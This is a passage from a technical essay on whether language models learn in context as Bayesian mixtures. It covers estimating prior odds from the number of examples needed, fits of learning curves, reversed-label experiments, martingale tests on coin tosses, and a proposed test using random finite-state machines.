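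The same explanation lowered GPT-5's accuracy at completing strings to 66.0%. Accuracy rose to 87.5% when the prompt described the machine as a house with coloured rooms and portals, but this was still below the 6-gram. Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-5 on only 30 machines, so these figures have margins of error of several percentage points. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the newest model in the comparison, so the results don't show how later models would do.

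*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) traces another part of the difficulty to the models themselves, using tasks that define new meanings within the prompt. Open models often encoded the new meanings in their internal states but struggled to use them in their answers. Even the best closed reasoning models in the tests could not use new patterns reliably. A Bayesian mixture always uses its posterior weights to predict, so no choice of hypothesis class can explain a gap between what a model encodes and what it does.

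Language models may handle a familiar operation with an unfamiliar name better when the name stays the same across the examples in a prompt. Tong and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-235B up to 50 examples of addition with the plus sign replaced. When every example used "×", the probabilities of the correct digits fluctuated at first and then settled. When each example used a randomly chosen wrong sign, the probabilities kept fluctuating after many examples. This evidence is only suggestive because the experiment used a single test sum and tracked changes in probability instead of accuracy.

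If "×" meant multiplication everywhere in the list, the rule "× means add" would have zero weight, and the list could not explain why the model settled down. Tong and colleagues prove that examples can overcome an instruction that never accompanied the task in training. Their proof depends on extending the model's scores to such instructions in a particular way, which they acknowledge the training distribution does not determine. A simpler explanation is that the model's effective prior already gives some weight to new pairings of symbols and operations. Random signs would then be harder because the model has to learn to ignore the sign.

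### Limits of Solomonoff's mixture

Solomonoff's class contains all the computable sources in these experiments, including the sum of a line and a wave (to any fixed precision), every three-state machine and every combination of steps. It doesn't contain the uncomputable sequence that Putnam's construction gives when applied to M, and M loses at least one bit per symbol on that sequence. M is then in the same position as the two coins, because its regret against every computable source stays bounded while its loss against the truth grows without limit.

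For a computable source, M's guarantee eventually takes effect, but this can take many observations. If a coin of bias 0.6 is added to the mixture of two coins with a prior weight of one in a million, it has a penalty of 20 bits, compared with one bit for the 3/4 coin. It saves 0.078 bits per toss, so it takes about 240 tosses to catch up. A new rule with a long description may likewise not catch up within a 50-token prompt.

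The three-state machines show how much it can help to describe the class in the prompt. Suppose that describing how such machines work takes 200 bits on some reference machine. M's guarantee for a particular three-state machine then allows a loss of about 216 bits, far more than the 29 bits that blind guessing would lose on the 29 outputs. A sentence that explains the class can remove most of those 200 bits and lower the bound to about 16 bits, which is less than blind guessing would lose.

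## What the number of examples needed shows about a model's prior

A model that learns a task from five examples probably gave that task a fair amount of prior weight. If the model predicts as a Bayesian mixture, the number of examples also shows roughly how much prior weight the task had relative to its main competitor.

### From examples to prior odds

Suppose the examples in a prompt follow a task t, while a rival task r starts with more weight. The evidence against r adds up from one example to the next, so after n examples

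log-odds on t = log( w(t) / w(r) ) + n · D

where D is the average evidence per example in bits, or the KL divergence from t to r. The odds are even when

n = log( w(r) / w(t) ) / D

The log prior odds against the task therefore equal the number of examples before the switch times D. A switch after five examples at 4 bits each suggests 20 bits, or odds of about a million to one against the task.

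An answer carries 4 bits if t predicts it with certainty and r gives it a probability of 1/16. With only these two tasks in the class, learning goes as follows:

| Examples seen | Weight on the true task | Probability of the next right answer | Loss on that answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.063 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.063 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.063 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.066 | 3.92 |
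| 4 | 0.06 | 0.118 | 3.09 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.531 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.945 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 20.00 |

The weight rises from 6% to 94% in two examples, although the evidence accumulates at a steady rate. The total loss is also 20 bits, because the mixture's regret against the true task approaches log(1/w). An experimenter can therefore estimate the prior odds from the total loss without knowing D.

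These odds are tiny compared with those an ordinary task might have to overcome on a bare reference machine. A crude program for labelling film reviews as positive or negative could store a thousand words with a label for each, at about 30 bits per word, or 30,000 bits. A program that labels reviews by tossing a coin is very short, and each yes-or-no label gives at most one bit of evidence against it. The word-list program would therefore need about 30,000 labelled reviews to gain more weight than the coin-tossing program, though shorter, less accurate lists would do so sooner. Language models often need only a handful of examples because they have already learned from their training text which words express approval, which leaves little for the prompt to specify.

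No prior can make every task this easy, because its weights add up to 1. If the rival has a weight of one in a thousand, at most about a billion tasks can have weights within 20 bits of the rival's, so nearly all long procedures must be slow to learn. Fast learning on ordinary tasks shows that the prior is concentrated on tasks like those in the training text.

The formula gives the odds of the task against its rival, which set only an upper limit on the task's weight. If the odds are one to a million, the task's weight is at most one in a million. If the rival's weight is one in a thousand, the task's weight is one in a billion.

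### Sharp switches on repeating patterns

D is easiest to calculate for a rule that correctly predicts every toss of a coin. Each toss gives one bit of evidence for the rule over the hypothesis that the coin is fair, so the number of tosses before the switch equals the prior odds against the rule, measured in bits.

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models longer and longer stretches of repeating patterns. When they asked whether a sequence came from a random process or a non-random algorithm, the answer switched sharply from confidently "random" to confidently "non-random" on all nine patterns. They also had the models continue a sequence. For the pattern heads, tails, tails, only three of the 64 possible six-toss continuations are correct, and GPT-3.5 strongly favoured these after 39 tosses. If the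 alternative was a fair coin, the prior odds against the rule were at most about 39 bits.

The rival hypothesis probably differed slightly from a fair coin, because GPT-3.5's own "random" sequences avoided long runs, as people's do. Bigelow and colleagues partly reproduced this with a formula that makes tails less likely the more often it came up in the last five tosses. Against that rival, heads-tails-tails still gives 0.99 bits of evidence per toss, but alternating heads and tails gives only 0.74, so the alternating pattern would need about a third more tosses to overcome the same prior odds.

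An exact average over several hypotheses can change quickly. If each toss gives one bit of evidence for the rule, the weight on the rule goes from 10% to 90% in about six tosses. The paper interprets the sharp changes as evidence that the models pick the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging, but only a clearly faster switch would count against averaging.

### Fitting prior weights to learning curves

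For most tasks nobody knows D in advance. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, estimated it together with the prior weights by fitting a formula to the whole learning curve. The probability of the right answer after n examples is

( ρ₁ · P₁^(an+1) + ρ₂ · P₂^(an+1) ) / ( ρ₁ · P₁^(an) + ρ₂ · P₂^(an) )

Here ρ₁ is the prior weight of the true task and ρ₂ is that of its rivals. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the true task and its rivals, respectively, give to the right answer, and the coefficient a measures how much each example counts. D in the earlier formula is a · log(P₁/P₂).

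Arora and colleagues first tested this on GINC, the artificial language of Xie and colleagues, in which each of the five concepts has a known prior weight of one fifth. The fitted weights were noisy but roughly equal, and longer examples brought them closer to equality. When they trained the networks further on one of the concepts, the fitted weight eventually shifted abruptly to that concept, and larger networks needed more training before this happened. Both results suggest that the fitted weights carry some information about the networks' priors.

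The quality of the fit is weaker evidence. The table gives each formula's typical error as a fraction of the average probability. The simplified Bayesian formula uses one probability per concept for all examples from other concepts, while the full version uses a separate probability for each pair of concepts.

| Formula | GINC, whole curve | GINC, predicted from the first 5% | Seven language models |
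|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, simplified | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Bayesian, full | 0.027 | 0.182 | |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic curve in log n | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The simplified Bayesian formula was the best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning, but the full version was the worst. The simplified formula's success may therefore be due as much to having few adjustable numbers as to Bayes' theorem. On the seven language models, which had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. For these reasons, Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

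Curves that fit equally well can imply very different prior odds. In the logistic formula, the log-odds grow with log n instead of n. At zero examples, this formula gives the task no weight, while the Bayesian formula might give it a weight of one in a million.

A more recent measurement suggests that evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) adds a term proportional to N^(1−α) to the log prior odds, where N is the number of examples. If α were 0.5, 64 examples would count as 8. If the first example provided 4 bits of evidence, a switch after 64 examples would then suggest prior odds of 32 bits, compared with 256 bits under the undiscounted formula. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* applies the same discount to training steps.

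They tested the model on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with up to 128 examples. Each example was a yes-or-no question about whether Llama would say a given statement, paired with the answer of a particular persona, such as a moral nihilist. They also added a vector representing the persona to Llama's internal activations. If the vector changes only the prior odds and not the evidence per example, the switch should move to an earlier or later example. For vector strengths not used in the fit, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities. This is good support for treating prior odds and evidence as separate quantities, but it does not show that the fitted numbers would carry over to other tasks, because the same personas appeared in both the fit and the test.

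### Reversed labels and the choice of rival

Reversing the labels in a prompt, so that good reviews count as "negative", puts the examples in conflict with the training text. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), researchers reversed a growing share of the labels but scored the answers against the original ones. With every label reversed, a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%. The accuracy of large models fell below chance, while that of small models hardly changed.

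*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared usual, arbitrary and reversed labels in open models with 40 to 70 billion parameters. The models learned usual labels fastest and reversed labels slowest. Accuracy on reversed labels rose well above chance but seemed to level off before the prompt reached its maximum length. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) also reports severe problems with reversed labels, in a task of deciding whether a series of steps leads back to its starting point. Fine-tuning the model worked much better than only giving it examples in the prompt.

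Taken at face value, the formula gives absurdly high prior odds against label reversal, even though "reverse the labels" takes only a few words to describe. If the usual task gives a reversed label a probability of 1/16, each reversed example provides 4 bits of evidence against the usual task. A model that hasn't switched after 100 examples must then have prior odds of at least 400 bits against reversal.

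Rivals other than the usual labels may be part of the explanation. A task must overtake every rival before it leads, so the switch comes at the largest value of log(w(r)/w(t))/D across the rivals r. Suppose the prior odds against reversed labels are 10 bits relative to the usual labels and 8 bits relative to random labels. If each example gives 4 bits of evidence for reversal over the usual labels, reversal overtakes them at the third example. Each example gives only one bit over random labels, so overtaking them takes eight examples. An experimenter who sees a switch after eight examples and considers only the usual labels would infer prior odds of 32 bits instead of 10.

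A lasting plateau in accuracy would be harder to explain this way. With a fixed D, the evidence eventually overcomes any finite odds, so a mixture that gives reversal some weight should end up following it. If the plateau is real, the model either discounts later examples heavily or does not update as a mixture.

### Learning a task instead of recognising it

The formula also assumes that the model only has to recognise the task. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), by Lin and Lee, uses linear functions to analyse how recognising a task differs from learning a new one. A linear function of eight inputs has eight unknown coefficients, so even a model with all its prior weight on linear functions needs at least eight noise-free examples to determine an arbitrary one.

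A model might also improve by finding an example similar to the test input and copying its answer. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) cites Bertsch and colleagues, who tested only classification and found that the gains from many examples came mainly from such retrieval. The number of examples needed would then depend on how well the examples cover the possible inputs.

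### Whether language models update as mixtures

When the order of observations carries no information, a Bayesian forecast has the *martingale property*, meaning that the forecast for the next observation equals the forecast for any later one, averaged over what might come in between. For example, after 30 heads in 50 tosses, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 31/52 on the next toss. The probability of heads on the toss after that, averaged over the two possible outcomes of the next toss, is also 31/52.

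In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave language models 50 coin tosses, had them generate 25 or 100 more, and checked whether their forecasts drifted. When generating 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. When generating 100, more models drifted outside that range. On numbers from a normal distribution, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 also remained too uncertain about the coin as tosses accumulated, because their uncertainty shrank too slowly. Falck, Wang and Holmes conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

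The longer runs are a harsher test than a few-shot prompt because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small errors build up when a model reads its own output. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one error. Errors don't build up this way in a few-shot prompt, because someone else supplied the examples. The finding that uncertainty shrinks slowly is more relevant to few-shot prompts, because it means that each observation counts for less than it should.

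Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that no exact mixture would behave as these models do, and ask how many bits the difference costs. They prove that the average loss over different orders of the examples equals the loss of a predictor that averages its forecasts over those orders, plus an extra amount for using a single order. After 256 coin tosses, the forecasts of two Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters cost 0.020 and 0.011 bits per toss more than the exact Bayesian forecast. (These figures are for forecasts with 1% of uniform guessing mixed in.)

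Those gaps are small but not negligible. By that point, the exact Bayesian forecast loses only about 0.003 bits per toss from not knowing the coin's bias, so the models were several times further from that forecast than it was from the truth. If the gap were the same on every toss, it would add up to between 3 and 5 bits over 256 tosses. An error of that size would still allow a useful estimate of prior odds of 20 bits, but not of 3 bits.

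Other coin experiments give conflicting evidence about the source of the errors. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly follow Bayesian updates and that most deviations come from poor priors. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 tosses, one per turn, and compared their forecasts with Laplace's rule. Small models' forecasts were often too close to one half, while larger models' forecasts were often too close to 0 or 1. However, the prompt asked the model to "Predict the next flip", and the best single guess for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads, so a large model that put nearly all its probability on heads may have been following the prompt correctly.

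The formula overstates the prior odds against a task if the model updates too weakly on each example, and understates them if it updates too strongly. For instance, if each example provides 4 bits of evidence but the model gives it half its proper weight, overcoming prior odds of 20 bits takes ten examples instead of five, and the formula gives 40 bits. Experimenters could first calibrate the model on tasks with known odds, as Arora and colleagues did with GINC, but the correction might not be the same for other tasks.

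### Total loss as a description length

Even if a model were perfectly Bayesian, fast learning of common tasks would not show whether its prior was a list of those tasks or M conditioned on the training text. Both would learn the tasks about equally fast, because the text makes the tasks' descriptions short for M. The two priors differ on procedures that are absent from the text and have long descriptions, which a universal prior would eventually learn. Fast learning of common tasks would still be evidence against M on a bare machine.

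For such procedures, total loss is a better measure than the number of examples, and it doesn't require the model to be Bayesian. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) treats a model's summed prediction loss over a prompt as a code length for the data, given the model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) subtracts the final predictor's loss on the same data from this total to estimate that predictor's description length. An ordinary learning algorithm has to be retrained after every example to calculate the total exactly, but a language model gives all the losses in one pass through the prompt.

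Elmoznino and colleagues measured GPT-4's loss on a version of Mastermind. The hidden code has eight digits from 1 to 6, and each example gives a guess, how many of its digits are in the right place, and how many are correct but in the wrong place. There are about 1.7 million codes, so a mixture over all of them would lose at most 21 bits in total on the answers, however many guesses the prompt contained. GPT-4 received a description of the task as well as examples, but its loss was far higher than that of a small transformer trained on Mastermind, and higher than that of a baseline that only tracks how often each answer occurs.

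The prompt described the game, so GPT-4's poor result could have causes other than a missing hypothesis. GPT-4 may have been unable to work out which codes fitted the guesses without writing down intermediate steps. Even the small transformer, which was trained only on Mastermind codes, had trouble using long prompts. With many examples, it did worse than an ordinary network trained from scratch on the same guesses. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so its result doesn't show what current models can do.

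### A test with procedures of increasing length

A more informative experiment would use random procedures of several lengths and measure how the total loss grows with length. It could build on the three-state machines that Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama used. Each machine would read one of four letters at a time, move to a new state according to a random table, and output the 0 or 1 attached to that state. Specifying a machine would take about 33 bits with 4 states, 92 with 8 and 232 with 16. The experimenter would draw new machines after the model's training had ended, show the model 5,000 letters with their outputs for each machine, and add up its losses on the outputs.

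For machines drawn at random, no predictor can do better on average than one bit of loss for each bit the outputs reveal about the machine. This limit holds for any training text, any reference machine and any method of prediction. If the outputs eventually identify the machine, the best possible average loss is therefore about 92 bits for 8 states and 232 for 16. The hypothesis classes give different guarantees, where c is the cost of specifying this kind of machine:

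| Hypothesis class | 8 states | 16 states |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the training text only | None | None |
| Those tasks, plus machines with up to 8 states | 92 bits + c | None |
| All programs, conditioned on the training text | 92 bits + c | 232 bits + c |

Where the table says "None", the loss can keep growing for as long as the outputs continue.

The constant c depends on the training text and the reference machine, but it cancels when we subtract the total loss on the smaller machines from the total loss on the larger ones. The descriptions differ by 140 bits, so a universal prior should lose about 140 bits more on the larger machines. A model that loses 400 bits more loses about 2.9 bits for each additional bit of description. If its total loss is still rising steadily at the end of the prompt, it hasn't learned the procedure.

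Failure could have several causes, and further conditions would help to separate them:

- With the machine's full table in the prompt, failure would show that the model cannot carry out the procedure even when it knows it.
- With a general description of such machines but no table, a large improvement would suggest that the model had given this kind of machine too little weight.
- With random labels attached to made-up words, a model needs only memory. It should lose one bit when each word first appears and almost nothing when the word returns.
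- With time to reason before each answer, a model might manage inferences that are too long for a single pass through the network. Repeated samples could then estimate its probabilities.

Computation would remain a problem, because nobody can check all 2²³² descriptions of the larger machines one by one. The experimenter should therefore also run a practical learning algorithm on the same outputs. If the algorithm fails too, the model's failure is weak evidence about its prior.

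A model could pass this test even if its hypothesis class did not contain every program. Textbooks describe finite-state machines, so a class of familiar kinds of machine with arbitrary tables could be enough. Repeating the test with newly invented kinds of procedure would make that explanation less likely. But a finite class that contained all of those procedures would also pass, so the results could show only how far the model's effective prior extends.
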